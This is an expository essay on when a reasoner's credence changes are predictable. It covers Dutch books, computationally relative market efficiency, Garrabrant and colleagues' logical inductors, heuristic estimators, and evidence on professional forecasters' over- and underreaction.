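A bookmaker may also know more than the agent about the agent's own mind. Mahtani adapts an example from the philosopher Peter Milne. Charlotte is 75% confident that London is a capital city, but only 80% confident that this is her credence. The bookmaker can see both figures in his spreadsheet. She sells him a ticket for £0.80 that pays him £1 if her credence is 75%, so she is certain to lose £0.20. It seems excessive to call her incoherent, since a coherent person can be unsure of her blood group or whether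 she is in love. Charlotte is not incoherent by Mahtani's test, because a bookmaker who doesn't know what "credence" means can't be sure of winning the bet.

The agent in Zollman and Dorst's coin example, who becomes certain after heads but stays at 50% after tails, doesn't know her own credences either. To find out how much of her losses this ignorance explains, Zollman and Dorst compare her with an "unstable" agent, who changes her credences in the same way but always knows what they are.

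The unstable agent is sure today that she will be at 50% tomorrow only if the coin lands tails. If that happens, she will notice that she is at 50%, but she won't infer tails. Instead she will take seriously a possibility that she rules out today, that the coin landed heads and she failed to become certain of it. The bookmaker can exploit this with two bets that he fixes in advance:

| What happens | Bet she accepts today | Bet she accepts tomorrow | Her total |
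|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, and she becomes certain of it | −$1 | $0 | −$1 |
| Heads, but she stays at 50% | −$100 | +$7 | −$93 |
| Tails, and she stays at 50% | +$2 | −$3 | −$1 |

Today she gives no credence to the middle row and expects to gain 50 cents on average from the first bet. If she is at 50% tomorrow, she will split her credence equally between the two lower rows and expect to gain $2 from the second bet. She takes both bets and loses at least $1.

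No fixed set of bets can guarantee a loss for the agent who doesn't know her own credences. Tomorrow she will either have the same credences as today or be certain of the truth, so by her present standards, leaving a decision to her future self can't be worse than making it now. The bookmaker can be sure of a profit only if he learns which of the two has happened, and the agent herself can't tell.

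She can still foresee the average drift of 25 points, but she can't remove it by raising her credence today. If she raises it to 75% and still plans to leave it unchanged after tails, her expected later credence becomes 0.75 × 100% + 0.25 × 75%, or about 94%. She would have to keep raising her credence until she was certain of heads before anyone had tossed the coin.

The reasoner could learn her credence tomorrow by asking herself what price she would accept. Zollman and Dorst suggest that this may be like using a brain scanner, in which case it's unclear that she is irrational for not doing it. Or it may be like drawing an obvious conclusion from things she already believes, in which case she is open to criticism. They don't choose between the two, so it can be unclear whether a fact is within a reasoner's reach even when it concerns her own mind.

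A reasoner can also be at fault without facing a sure loss. Someone who is 75% confident of heads and 75% confident of tails would normally pay 75 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the coin lands heads and another 75 cents for one worth $1 if it lands tails, losing 50 cents either way. If her actions follow her credences only roughly, she will sometimes refuse a ticket, so no bookmaker can be certain of winning. She still loses on average, and her credences are just as inconsistent.

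### Efficient for whom?

Financial economists have a similar puzzle. According to the efficient market hypothesis, prices reflect all available information, so nobody should be able to forecast price changes. Yet some traders appear to make steady profits by studying past prices. Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola (2018), in *A Computational View of Market Efficiency*, suggest that both can be true. They call a market efficient with respect to resources S, such as time or memory, if no strategy using S can make a profit. A hedge fund with powerful computers might then profit in a market that looks efficient to a day trader.

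In one model, the daily returns on a single good follow a repeating pattern. A trader with memory m sees only the last m returns and guesses whether the next will be positive or negative, gaining a point for each correct guess and losing one for each mistake. Suppose the repeating pattern is −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, 2. A trader who remembers two days sees −1 followed by 1 three times per cycle. The next return is negative twice and positive once, so the trader does best by guessing negative, which is wrong once every seven days. Remembering three or four days doesn't raise the score, but a trader who remembers five can get every day right.

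Hasanhodzic and colleagues prove that for any length of memory there is a market in which traders with that memory can't profit but traders who remember one more day can. In the simplest case, the returns on the first two days are +1 or −1, each set by a fair coin toss. The third day's return is the product of the first two, and then the cycle restarts. Yesterday's return alone never helps to predict today's. But a trader who always guesses the product of the last two returns will be right every third day and break even on average on the others.

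The researchers then let trades affect returns. A correct guess moves the return one point towards zero, and a mistake moves it one point further away. In the seven-day example, the trader with a two-day memory moves six of the returns to zero and raises the last from 2 to 3. When such traders traded repeatedly on a similar pattern, they produced a bubble of much larger returns, which did not form when the traders remembered three days.

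Traders with longer memories can profit from patterns that shorter-memory traders create. Hasanhodzic and colleagues construct a market with two stretches of returns that end in opposite directions but look identical to a long-memory trader just before the end, so this trader can't profit from the endings. A short-memory trader can find a profit in only one of the stretches and, by taking it, reduces a return there from 30 to 29. The long-memory trader can now tell the stretches apart and predict both endings. If another long-memory trader had gone first, they would have traded in both stretches and left them looking alike. The short-memory trader did as well as anyone with that memory could, so the long-memory trader's extra profit is not evidence that the short-memory trader made a mistake.

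In *Pragmatic Information, Computation, and the Efficient Market Hypothesis*, Weinberger (2026) reaches a similar view by comparing types of computing machine. A message can look random to a simple machine and leave its beliefs unchanged, even though a more powerful machine can make sense of it. He concludes that we should ask whether a market appears efficient to a participant with a given amount of computing power.

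The same definition can apply to a person's credences if we look at a long series of them. A single credence isn't enough because, for any one claim the person is unsure of, either "always buy" or "always sell" will make money, and neither takes any thought. If the person gives each of many odd 40-digit numbers a 2.2% chance of being prime, those credences are efficient for bettors who check only that each number is odd and has 40 digits. They aren't efficient for a bettor who also adds up the digits, because this reveals that a third of the numbers are divisible by 3, and the bettor can sell tickets on those being prime without ever paying out.

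Someone who gives every number a 10% chance of being prime is much easier to beat. A bettor can profit by always selling them tickets, without memory or calculation. But on the first day, a person without the prime number theorem or any past results could not have known that this strategy would win. The definition counts the resources needed to use a strategy, not those needed to discover it, so a drift that is easy to exploit may still be one that only an outside observer can detect.

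### Three ways to judge the same guess

An ideal Bayesian, who has unlimited computing power, would know at once whether the number is prime. By this standard, the 2.2% credence falls short, and so does any other ignorance of logic. The standard has the advantage of staying the same however much computing power the reasoner has. It also explains why testing the number is an improvement.

The obvious complaint is that careful and careless people are both at fault under this standard. A defender can reply by measuring how far each falls short. One measure is the squared difference between each credence and the truth (1 for a prime, 0 for any other number), averaged over many odd 40-digit numbers. The ideal reasoner scores 0, the person who answers 2.2% scores about 0.0215, and the one who answers 10% scores about 0.0276. Nearly four fifths of the careless person's error comes from not testing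 the numbers, and the remaining 0.0061 comes from using the wrong rate. But the ideal is a poor guide for someone who can't reach it. Zollman and Dorst point out that when an agent can't have every ideal property, it may be a mistake to insist on one of them.

Reliabilists, of whom Alvin Goldman was the best known, judge a belief by how well the process that produced it tends to perform. If the 10% figure comes from a misprint in a respected textbook, the reader has no reason to doubt it, but a reliabilist would still call the process defective. Anyone deciding whether to rely on the reader's credences should care about the misprint. It is hard, though, to choose which cases should count when judging a process. Assigning a 2.2% probability that a number is prime is reliable for random odd 40-digit numbers, but not if someone supplies only primes.

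On the third approach, we judge reasoners by what they could have worked out with their own information and computing power. The 2.2% is a good credence for someone who has had time only to see that the number is odd, but someone with good records within easy reach is at fault for holding the 10%. This seems the fairest way to criticise a reasoner, but it can excuse too much. Zollman and Dorst consider an agent who can't learn from her own behaviour. They accept that such a limit could excuse her drift, but worry that this comes close to allowing anyone a failure they can't avoid. The excuse is more convincing if we can describe the limit without mentioning the failure, as we can with a memory that lasts only two days.

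These approaches conflict less than they seem, because a credence can be at fault in different ways. It is irrational if it doesn't fit what the reasoner could readily have worked out. It is unreliable if it comes from a process that tends to go wrong in the conditions where the reasoner uses it. The reasoner is blameworthy if we could reasonably have expected them to do better.

| Credence that a number is prime | Irrational? | Unreliable? | Blameworthy? |
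|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2% for a random number that an onlooker has already tested | No | No | No |
| 2.2% for each number from someone who secretly picks only primes | No | Yes | No |
| 10% from a misprinted textbook, with no past results to check | No | Yes | No |
| 10% from a person with a high fever who has just read that the rate is about 2% | Yes | Yes | No |
| 10% from a careless person who has just read the same thing | Yes | Yes | Yes |

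A reasoner isn't irrational or blameworthy merely because a better-informed observer can foresee their drift. They may be unreliable, but one surprising prime isn't enough to show that. The observer would need to find the same kind of error across the cases the reasoner normally meets.

The reader of the misprinted textbook can also come to be at fault, once they have recorded a hundred or so results. Their next guess of 10% will be no less accurate than their first, but by then they could have known better from those results.

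## What can a reasoner with limited computing power guarantee about its own drift?

A person who guesses that one number in ten is prime could learn from a hundred results that the guess is too high, but only if they check. Garrabrant and colleagues wanted a way of forming beliefs about mathematics that would pick up any such pattern, as long as a computer could use the pattern quickly enough to make money by betting. They call a sequence of credences that meets this standard a logical inductor. They prove that a computer program can produce one, and that in the long run a logical inductor stops expecting its own credences to drift.

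### Prices, proofs and traders

Each day the reasoner gives a credence to every sentence in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and treats that credence as a price. If its credence in a sentence is 0.75, anyone can buy a share from it or sell one to it for 75 cents, and the share pays $1 if the sentence is true.

Meanwhile, a slow but reliable source, which Garrabrant and colleagues call the deductive process, releases theorems. They compare it to a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to an official database. In their standard example, by day n it has released every theorem of ordinary arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner's task is to give high credence to provable sentences long before their proofs arrive.

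The traders are programs that read the prices so far and place orders. A trader must produce its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n, so its time limit grows each day, but too slowly for tasks that need exponentially growing time. It can trade without interpreting the sentences. For example, if a sentence and its double negation have different prices, a trader can buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one.

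A trader's orders must also change smoothly as prices change. Otherwise, a trader could make money at any price from a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A share is worth $1 at any price below 50 cents and nothing at any other price, so the trader would buy below 50 cents and sell at 50 cents or above. If it has to switch gradually, it neither buys nor sells at some price in between.

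### When does a trader exploit the prices?

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof comes out on day 100, the trader has already spent $49.50 on 99 shares that could have been worthless, given only the theorems released before then. From day 100, every share is certain to be worth $1, so the trader gains 50 cents a day without end.

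To value a trader's holdings on a given day, Garrabrant and colleagues consider every way of labelling sentences true or false that fits the theorems released so far. Each labelling gives the holdings a value, and together these values are the trader's plausible net worth. A trader exploits the prices if its plausible net worth over all days is bounded below but not above, meaning that its possible losses never exceed some fixed sum while its possible gains have no limit.

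A trader can exploit the prices even if the shares never pay out. Suppose we can prove that at least one of two sentences is true, but can't prove either one individually. A trader that buys ten shares in one at 20 cents and ten in the other at 30 cents has spent $5 on holdings worth at least $10. If it can keep making such trades, it exploits the prices without ever learning which sentence is true.

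A sequence of prices is a logical inductor if no trader that runs in polynomial time exploits it. This standard is weaker than a ban on Dutch books, because a logical inductor may lose money to a trader many times, as long as the total loss stays finite.

### Setting prices against every trader at once

The program that Garrabrant and colleagues construct begins by listing every possible trader, pairing each computer program with each polynomial time limit and cutting the program off when its time runs out. On day n, it combines the first n traders into one large trader. It runs a copy of each with a budget of $1, another with $2, and so on, scaling down any order that might take a copy over its budget. It then adds the orders together, halving the weight with each step down the list and each extra dollar of budget, so the combined trader can never lose more than $2.

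Next, the program looks for prices at which the combined trader can't make money. Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, because the trader's orders change smoothly with prices. At those prices, the trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't make a profit. The program tries lists of prices until it finds one close enough to those prices that the combined trader can gain at most 1/2^n dollars on day n, whichever sentences are true. Its total gain therefore never reaches $1.

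If any trader on the list could exploit the prices, the combined trader would also gain without limit, because it always includes a fixed fraction of that trader's orders. But the combined trader gains less than $1, so no trader on the list exploits the prices.

### Four theorems about future beliefs

Sentences in the language can describe the program's own credences, so a logical inductor has credences about what it will believe later. Garrabrant and colleagues prove four theorems about these credences. In the theorems, P_n is the inductor's credence on day n, and E_n is its expected value of an uncertain quantity on that day. f(n) is any later day, near or distant, given by a rule that is easy to compute. The theorems cover sequences with one sentence φ_n, or one quantity X_n between 0 and 1, for each day. A computer must be able to write these down quickly, even if working out whether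 a sentence is true or what a quantity equals would take far longer. The sign ≈ means that the gap between the two sides shrinks to zero as n grows.

The theorem called Expected Future Expectations is

E_n(X_n) ≈ E_n(E_f(n)(X_n))

so the inductor's estimate of a quantity today matches what it expects to estimate later. For the truth of a sentence, this becomes No Expected Net Update:

P_n(φ_n) ≈ E_n(P_f(n)(φ_n))

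This is the martingale property for a reasoner who learns by thinking, and it holds approximately.

An average can hide errors that cancel, as it did for the listener who was bound to believe Persi's report of a coin toss completely. A conditional form of the theorem rules this out:

E_n(X_n × w_f(n)) ≈ E_n(E_f(n)(X_n) × w_f(n))

Here w_f(n) is a weight between 0 and 1 that can depend smoothly on the inductor's prices up to day f(n). In this example, the weight is 1 if the later credence in heads is high and 0 if it is low. Persi's listener has a 50% chance of hearing "heads" and thinks the report would be right 95% of the time, so the left side is 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475. The right side is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, because the listener would be certain of heads after hearing "heads". A logical inductor could not keep such a gap between the two sides indefinitely.

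The last theorem, Self-Trust, is close to Reflection. Roughly, if we ask an inductor how likely a sentence is, supposing that it will later be more than 95% confident of it, the answer will be at least 95%. The exact form is

E_n(1(φ_n) × w) ≳ p_n × E_n(w)

where 1(φ_n) is 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if not, and w rises gradually from 0 to 1 as the later credence passes p_n. The sign ≳ means that any shortfall on the left shrinks to zero.

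The rise is gradual because of paradoxical sentences. Suppose φ_n is true exactly when the inductor's credence in it on day f(n) is below 50%. If that credence turns out to be exactly 50%, φ_n is false, so an inductor that supposes this should now give φ_n a credence near zero. If it supposes only that the later credence will be extremely close to 50%, it gives φ_n roughly 50%. A reasoner can therefore rightly disagree with a precisely specified future credence in such a sentence and still expect no drift on average.

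### A trader that profits from foreseen drift

Suppose No Expected Net Update failed, and the inductor repeatedly had a credence of 0.60 in φ_n while expecting that credence to be 0.70 on day f(n). For 70 cents, a trader could sell the inductor a promise to pay whatever a share in φ_n costs on day f(n). (A bundle of 100 tickets closely approximates this promise. The first pays one cent if the later price is above zero, the second pays one cent if it is above one cent, and so on.) The trader would spend 60 of the 70 cents on a share in φ_n, sell the share on day f(n), and use the proceeds to keep the promise. The trader would keep the remaining ten cents whatever the later price was.

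The promise makes the profit certain, which reselling the rain ticket alone did not. The inductor puts a price on its own future prices, so it will buy the promise.

The trader waits for the deductive process to confirm each result before starting the next deal, so it never risks more than a dollar. If the ten-point gap kept coming back, the trader's gains would have no limit. So a logical inductor can leave such a gap only finitely many times, and the same holds for any smaller gap of fixed size.

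The trader relies only on two prices that the inductor sets on the same day, so it profits only from drift that the inductor itself expects.

### Drift that the reasoner doesn't expect

The person who gives every odd 40-digit number a 10% chance of being prime would be safe from this trader, because they don't expect the 8-point fall. A reasoner can therefore satisfy No Expected Net Update and still drift.

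Garrabrant and colleagues cover this kind of mistake with separate theorems about bias, which concern the running average of the difference between the inductor's credence in each claim and the claim's truth value (1 or 0). They prove that this average comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often, and that if it converges, it converges to zero. The same holds for any infinite subset of the claims that an efficient program can select, such as those to which the inductor gives a credence of about 80%.

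The inductor's running average error may not converge if true claims come in large, unpredictable clusters, and the inductor can then look badly biased for long stretches. The average error goes to zero, however, if an efficient program can always determine whether each claim is true before the inductor has to assign a probability to the next.

A logical inductor may start out giving "this number is prime" a probability of 10%, like a person with no records, but it can't keep overestimating forever. Its list of traders contains every efficiently computable strategy, including the ones that look foolish, so nobody has to know in advance that always selling the claim for ten cents will make money.

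### Sevens in the digits of π

Some sequences contain no pattern that an efficient trader can use. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example from the decimal digits of π. Computers can find the nth digit in polynomial time, so the example uses digits much further out, at positions given by the fast-growing Ackermann function. In the function's most common version, the first three positions are 3, 7 and 61, and the fourth is far too large to write out. Claim n is that the digit at the nth of these positions is a 7.

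Suppose that a tenth of the claims are true, and that a tenth are still true in any endless selection that an efficient program can make, even if the program can consult the inductor's prices. Garrabrant and colleagues call such a sequence pseudorandom, and prove that the inductor's credence in claim n, on day n, approaches 10%. If it kept returning to 7% instead, a trader could buy a share for seven cents each time. One share in ten would pay $1, for an average profit of three cents. If the credence kept returning to 13%, a trader could make as much by selling. (Nobody has proved that the digits of π are random in this sense, so the 10% is conditional on it.)

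A machine with enough time to calculate the digits could buy the sevens, gaining 90 cents on each, and sell the others, gaining ten cents on each. The credences still don't drift across the sequence, because the rises and falls average to zero, as they did for the 40-digit numbers.

The theorem makes precise what the earlier sections assumed about the person with the pencil. A credence of 10% can be as good as any efficient method allows, even though a faster observer can predict how it will change for every digit. But if an efficient program could find sevens even slightly more often than one time in ten, the inductor would have to learn to do so too, and 10% would no longer be good enough.

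### The traders are weaker than the inductor

The guarantee covers only traders that run in polynomial time, and a logical inductor has to be slower than that. If an inductor could calculate its prices in polynomial time, a trader could run the same calculation in advance. For the earlier sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents, the trader would know the price before placing its order, and therefore whether the sentence was true. It could then place a fixed order to buy or sell, which the rule about smooth responses allows, and make at least 50 cents each time.

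Garrabrant and colleagues give no exact running time for their program, because it depends heavily on the order in which the program lists traders and tries prices. The program finds those prices by brute force, which makes it far too slow for practical use, and they present it only as a theoretical model.

An observer with as much computing power as the inductor could therefore beat it. For the paradoxical sentence, the observer's advantage doesn't come from extra speed. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the inductor's price for such sentences approaches 50 cents, until no efficient trader can tell which side of 50 cents it will fall on. An observer who runs a copy of the inductor might find that the price will be 49.99 cents and foresee a rise to $1. The inductor can't use this, because raising its price to 50 cents or more would make the sentence false. An observer may be able to predict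 a reasoner's drift merely because the credence being predicted is not the observer's own.

A logical inductor has more computing power than the traders it is guaranteed to resist. The theorems therefore do not rule out drift that is too complex for any of those traders to exploit but that a reasoner as powerful as the inductor could have worked out. This complicates the definition of drift foreseeable by the reasoner, which refers to the reasoner's own computing power.

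### How long is the long run?

These results all describe what happens as the number of days grows without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that a logical inductor remains one if somebody changes its credences on any finite number of days. A program could be 99% confident that 1 + 1 = 3 for its first million days and still be a logical inductor. So a finite record of credences can't show whether a reasoner meets the standard.

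The proof that the program works limits how much each trader can win, but the limit is very high. If a trader is number k on the list and never risks more than b dollars, it can win at most 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars, because otherwise the combined trader would gain more than it can. A trader that is tenth on the list and risks $1 can win up to $6,144. For the hundredth trader, the limit is about 8 × 10^30 dollars. If that trader made ten cents each time the inductor expected its credence to drift, the guarantee would allow this to happen more than 10^31 times. The program might learn much faster, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

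We also can't write a program that calculates, for every theorem and every level of confidence below 100%, a deadline by which the inductor's credence must have reached that level for good. The credence in any given theorem does eventually get as close to 100% as we like and stay there. But if we could calculate the deadlines, we could find out whether any sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while watching for a missed deadline, which would rule the sentence out. Logicians have shown that no program can determine, for every sentence of arithmetic, whether it is a theorem.

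The results show that a reasoner with limited computing power can avoid lasting drift of the kinds described. They don't show whether any particular reasoner has avoided it so far, or how many mistakes to allow for while it learns.

### Which future beliefs deserve trust?

The self-trust theorems apply to the credences that the inductor's program is defined to produce. If a hardware fault changes a number in the computer's memory, its later output may not be one of those credences, and the theorems give the inductor no reason to trust it. The theorems are therefore consistent with the exceptions to Reflection for drugs and failing memories, since a reasoner can trust its own method without trusting everything its brain or computer produces.

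A logical inductor doesn't have to trust every other logical inductor. If the deductive process eventually proves or refutes a sentence, all inductors that follow that process will end up agreeing on it. But some sentences can be neither proved nor refuted from the axioms. An inductor's credence in such a sentence settles strictly between 0 and 1, and the logical induction criterion doesn't determine the exact value, so one inductor might settle at 30% and another at 60%. Even if the second has run for much longer, the first has no general reason to regard 60% as an improvement on its own credence.

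An inductor can predict that another inductor's credence on such a question will change, or disagree with its final credence, without the other being at fault. Christensen makes a similar point about two people who disagree about rain, except that here no future observation will settle the question.

### Estimates that can't predict their own errors

Logical inductors improve by giving more influence to strategies that have made money so far. This helps little when someone has a single calculation to estimate and a few arguments about it. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) ask what a good estimate would be in that situation.

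One of their examples involves prime numbers. Let N be a billion. Among whole numbers near e^N, about one in a billion is prime, so the next 1,000N numbers should contain about 1,000 primes. We can be quite confident that there are between 500 and 2,000, although proving it might require far more calculation than anyone could do.

A heuristic estimator is a hypothetical program, G, that would make such guesses systematically. It takes a mathematical expression Y and a set of arguments Π, and returns G(Y | Π), its best estimate of Y based on those arguments. It doesn't look for arguments of its own, just as a proof checker doesn't have to find proofs.

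Suppose Y is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. Before the reasoner works out any of these digits, it should treat each as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, which gives an estimate of 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 lowers it to 90. After all 20 proofs, the estimate equals the true value, 78.

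Christiano and colleagues propose that a heuristic estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. They state this first as iterated estimation:

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

where Π′ is some or all of the arguments in Π. An estimator that has seen only the proof about √101 should estimate that its answer will still be 90.5 after the proof about √102. Someone who already knows that the next digit is 4 can foresee the fall to 90.

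They also propose a second condition, called error orthogonality:

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0

Here X is any other expression, and Π₁ and Π₂ each contain only arguments from Π. The first factor is the error in the estimate of Y. The condition requires this error to be unrelated, as far as the estimator can tell, to any estimate it could make from the arguments it has already used. Otherwise, the estimator could improve its estimate of Y by adding a multiple of its estimate of X. Persi's listener would fail a similar test, because their later credence is predictably too high when it is 100% and too low when it is 0%. The conditional form of No Expected Net Update has almost the same structure. With all terms on one side, it requires the inductor to expect its later error, multiplied by any permitted weight, to average out to about zero.

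Error orthogonality excludes better-informed observers by requiring that Π₂ contain nothing outside Π. Christiano and colleagues give an example without that restriction, in which X is the sixth digit of √101. The estimates of Y and X use no arguments, so they are 90 and 4.5, but the person evaluating the error has seen a proof that X is 5. That person estimates Y at 90.5, so the formula gives (90.5 − 90) × 4.5 = 2.25 instead of zero. The error is predictable only with a proof that the estimator didn't have, so the condition isn't violated.

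Christiano and colleagues point out that an estimator might satisfy iterated estimation just by repeating its current answer whenever it had to estimate its own later one, without reasoning any better about anything else. They don't know whether adding other sensible requirements, such as never contradicting a proof, would rule this out. They also find these conditions hard to use in designing an estimator, because even the simplest case involves the program's estimate of its own output, and nobody has written the program yet.

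They therefore consider an alternative, accuracy, which an outsider can check. An estimator is accurate if its errors average zero over a specified range of similar problems. It is accurate with respect to a predictor X if its errors multiplied by X also average zero. Giving each odd 40-digit number a 2.2% chance of being prime is accurate in the basic sense, while giving each a 10% chance is not. But the 2.2% estimate is not accurate with respect to whether 3 divides the number, because it is always too high for multiples of 3.

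Christiano and colleagues test accuracy on two estimation problems and find difficulties with both. The first is to estimate the expected product of several jointly normal random variables. They prove that finding an accurate linear estimator, the simplest kind, is #P-hard even for a small and simple set of predictors. This means it is at least as hard as a large class of counting problems with no known efficient solution. The second is to estimate the permanent of a matrix, which is a sum of products like the determinant but without the minus signs. Linear regression on three predictors gives an accurate estimator, but its estimate is sometimes negative for a matrix of positive numbers, whose permanent must be positive. A more natural estimator built from the same predictors avoids these negative estimates but isn't accurate.

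They conclude that defining good estimates by their average accuracy is unlikely to succeed. They leave open whether any other precise version of the principle would match our intuitions about how an estimator should behave.

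## When records show a pattern in past beliefs, could the reasoner have known it at the time?

A logical inductor eventually stops being wrong on average in any way that an efficient program could exploit, because it has an unlimited number of days and every past result to learn from. Most reasoners have short records, so an observer with a longer record can find a drift that the reasoner can't, even if the observer is no faster or cleverer.

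### Five thousand runs and twenty

Suppose a reasoner answers a long series of questions, and its credence rises by an average of 0.02 between its first impression and its final answer. On any one question, its credence may rise or fall by much more than that, since the changes have a standard deviation of 0.2. The average rise is only a tenth of the standard deviation, so nobody could detect it from a single question.

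The average of n independent changes has a standard error of 0.2/√n. For an observer with records of 5,000 runs, this is 0.0028, so a drift of 0.02 is about seven standard errors from zero, far too large to attribute to chance. For a reasoner that remembers only its last 20 runs, the standard error is 0.045, so the same drift is about 0.4 standard errors from zero. The average change will be negative in roughly a third of batches of 20 runs.

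The reasoner shouldn't subtract the full average of its 20 runs. Its error is 0.02 if it does nothing, but would typically be about 0.045 if it subtracted that average. A Bayesian would subtract only part of it. If the reasoner thinks that drifts of around 0.02 in either direction are typical, it should subtract about a sixth of a 20-run average, but 98% of a 5,000-run average. So even if it makes the best possible use of its 20 runs, it can still keep most of its drift.

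The drift would reach two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a pattern seriously, at about 400 runs. These figures assume that the runs are independent. If the observer's 5,000 runs were 50 attempts at each of 100 questions, and all the attempts at a question moved together, there would be only 100 independent cases, and the drift would be one standard error from zero.

### The average of many forecasts

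Economists have decades of records from professional forecasters. They usually look for predictable errors rather than predictable changes, but a forecast that is predictably too low will also predictably rise by the time the outcome is known.

Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, proposed a test that compares the latest revision of the average forecast with its later error. They fitted the line

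outcome − forecast = a + b × revision

If b is zero, the revision doesn't help to predict the error. If b is positive, forecasters revised too little, because outcomes tend to be above the new forecast after it rises and below it after it falls. *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2020), which extended Coibion and Gorodnichenko's work, reports that they found a b of 1.2 for US inflation. So when the average forecast rose by half a point, inflation was typically 0.6 points above the new forecast. Across 13 economic variables, b was significantly positive for eight and averaged about 0.7.

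Even perfectly rational forecasters would produce this apparent mistake if each had separate information. Suppose inflation will be 2 points above normal, and many forecasters each have a different clue about it. Real news and noise are equally large on average in each clue, so each forecaster sensibly moves their forecast half as far as the clue suggests. The noise cancels across the group, so the clues average 2 points. The average forecast therefore rises by 1 point and is still 1 point too low, so b is 1.

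None of the forecasters could have known this. Someone whose clue points to 2 can't tell how much of it is noise. Over many occasions with such a clue, inflation will average 1 point above normal, just as they forecast. Only someone who could see all the clues at once would know that the average forecast was too low. That average isn't any one person's belief, so it can drift predictably even if no individual's forecast does.

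### One person's revisions

When researchers compare each forecaster's errors with that forecaster's own revisions, differences in information between forecasters can't explain a correlation. Forecasters know how far they have just moved their own forecasts, even if they know little about other people's information. Under the standard definition of rational expectations, their revisions should therefore not predict their errors.

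Bordalo and colleagues applied this test to 22 series of forecasts, some running from 1968 to 2016, from two surveys of US professionals. Each survey had about 40 participants at a time. A negative b means that forecasters revised their forecasts too far. For the average forecast, b was positive in 17 series, but for individuals it was negative in 14, and significantly so at the 5% level in eight.

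| What they forecast | b for the average forecast | b for individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal GDP | 0.56 | −0.22 |
| Inflation (GDP price index) | 1.41 | 0.18 (not significant) |
| Unemployment | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| Top-rated corporate bond yields | −0.01 (not significant) | −0.22 |

A typo alone could make b negative, because a forecast entered too high raises the revision and lowers the forecast error. To rule this out, Bordalo and colleagues also compared errors in forecasts for one date with revisions of forecasts for another, and still found overreaction.

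They explain the opposite signs by supposing that forecasters react to their own news about 50% too strongly. In the inflation example, each forecaster would then move three quarters of the way to their clue instead of half. The average forecast would rise by 1.5 points, half a point short of the outcome, so the group would move too little. But each forecaster would move too far. One whose own clue was 2, for example, would forecast 1.5, although inflation averages only 1 after such a clue.

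Researchers still disagree about whether individuals underreact or overreact to new information. The economist Jeff Fuhrer found significant underreaction in individual responses to surveys of American consumers and of professional forecasters in the United States and Europe. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, suggest that both errors are common. In an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, they found overreaction to weak evidence and underreaction to strong evidence. A forecaster who wants to correct their own errors needs to know which error they are making, because a correction in the wrong direction makes it worse.

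Individual forecasters knew their own revisions, but to use them they also needed to know b, which Bordalo and colleagues estimated by pooling everyone's forecasts over decades. Half the participants contributed for about 16 quarters or fewer. For most variables, 20 to 30% of forecasters had a significantly negative b in their own records and could have found the pattern by the end of their time in the survey. The rest would have needed the pooled record. One of the two surveys publishes its data, so a forecaster today can look it up, but nobody could in 1968.

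The test therefore shows less about fault than it appears to, because a forecaster could have predicted the errors it identifies from their own revision only if they had also known b.

### Patterns that appear only afterwards

Tests of financial markets raise the same difficulty. Martin and Nagel (2021) point out in *Market Efficiency in the Age of Big Data* that investors have to work out how to forecast while they are forecasting. In their model of many companies, each company's future cash flows depend on many characteristics, and investors don't know how much weight each characteristic deserves. Investors estimate the weights by Bayesian methods, pulling uncertain estimates towards zero much as the reasoner with 20 runs did, and set prices accordingly.

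Suppose investors estimate that each extra factory adds $3 million to a company's profits, when the true figure is $4 million. They will underprice companies with many factories, whose shares will then do unusually well. A researcher who studies the returns years later will find that the number of factories predicted them. But the investors thought $2 million just as likely as $4 million, so they had no reason at the time to expect this. When investors have to estimate the effects of hundreds of characteristics from data on not many more companies, some estimates will be far off, and the researcher will find that those characteristics predicted returns too.

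In Martin and Nagel's model, investors make optimal use of what they know. Yet when the number of company characteristics is comparable to the number of companies, the standard tests reject market efficiency with high probability. Martin and Nagel find that out-of-sample tests remain informative. In these tests, the researcher estimates a pattern from data up to some date and checks whether it predicts what happens next. The pattern will stop predicting if investors have since learned what a characteristic, such as owning a factory, is worth. If it still predicts, investors could have profited from data they already had.

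The observer with 5,000 runs can do the same by measuring the drift in the first 2,500 and using it to predict the drift in the rest. Success would show that the earlier records were enough to foresee the later drift, but not that the reasoner had those records.

Even this kind of test is hard to interpret if the result depends on one long event. In the data that Bordalo and colleagues used, the average forecast of the ten-year US government bond rate was too high by about 0.49 points, more than four standard errors from zero. They think this was probably because interest rates declined over the period and forecasters adjusted only partially to the trend. But a forecaster in the 1980s couldn't have known how long the decline would last.

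*Learning about the Long Run* (Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2024) tests whether this kind of ignorance could account for the errors. The researchers simulated Bayesian forecasters who began with uncertain beliefs about how interest rates behave and updated them as each new figure arrived. Given initial beliefs they considered reasonable, the simulated forecasts had the same flaws as the real ones. They were biased, one error helped to predict the next, and revisions predicted errors. The researchers found this both for interest rate forecasts from 1980 to 2019 and for the US Congressional Budget Office's forecasts of economic growth from 1976 to 2019. The relevant features of the economy concern the very long run, and even a perfect Bayesian can take a very long time to learn about them.

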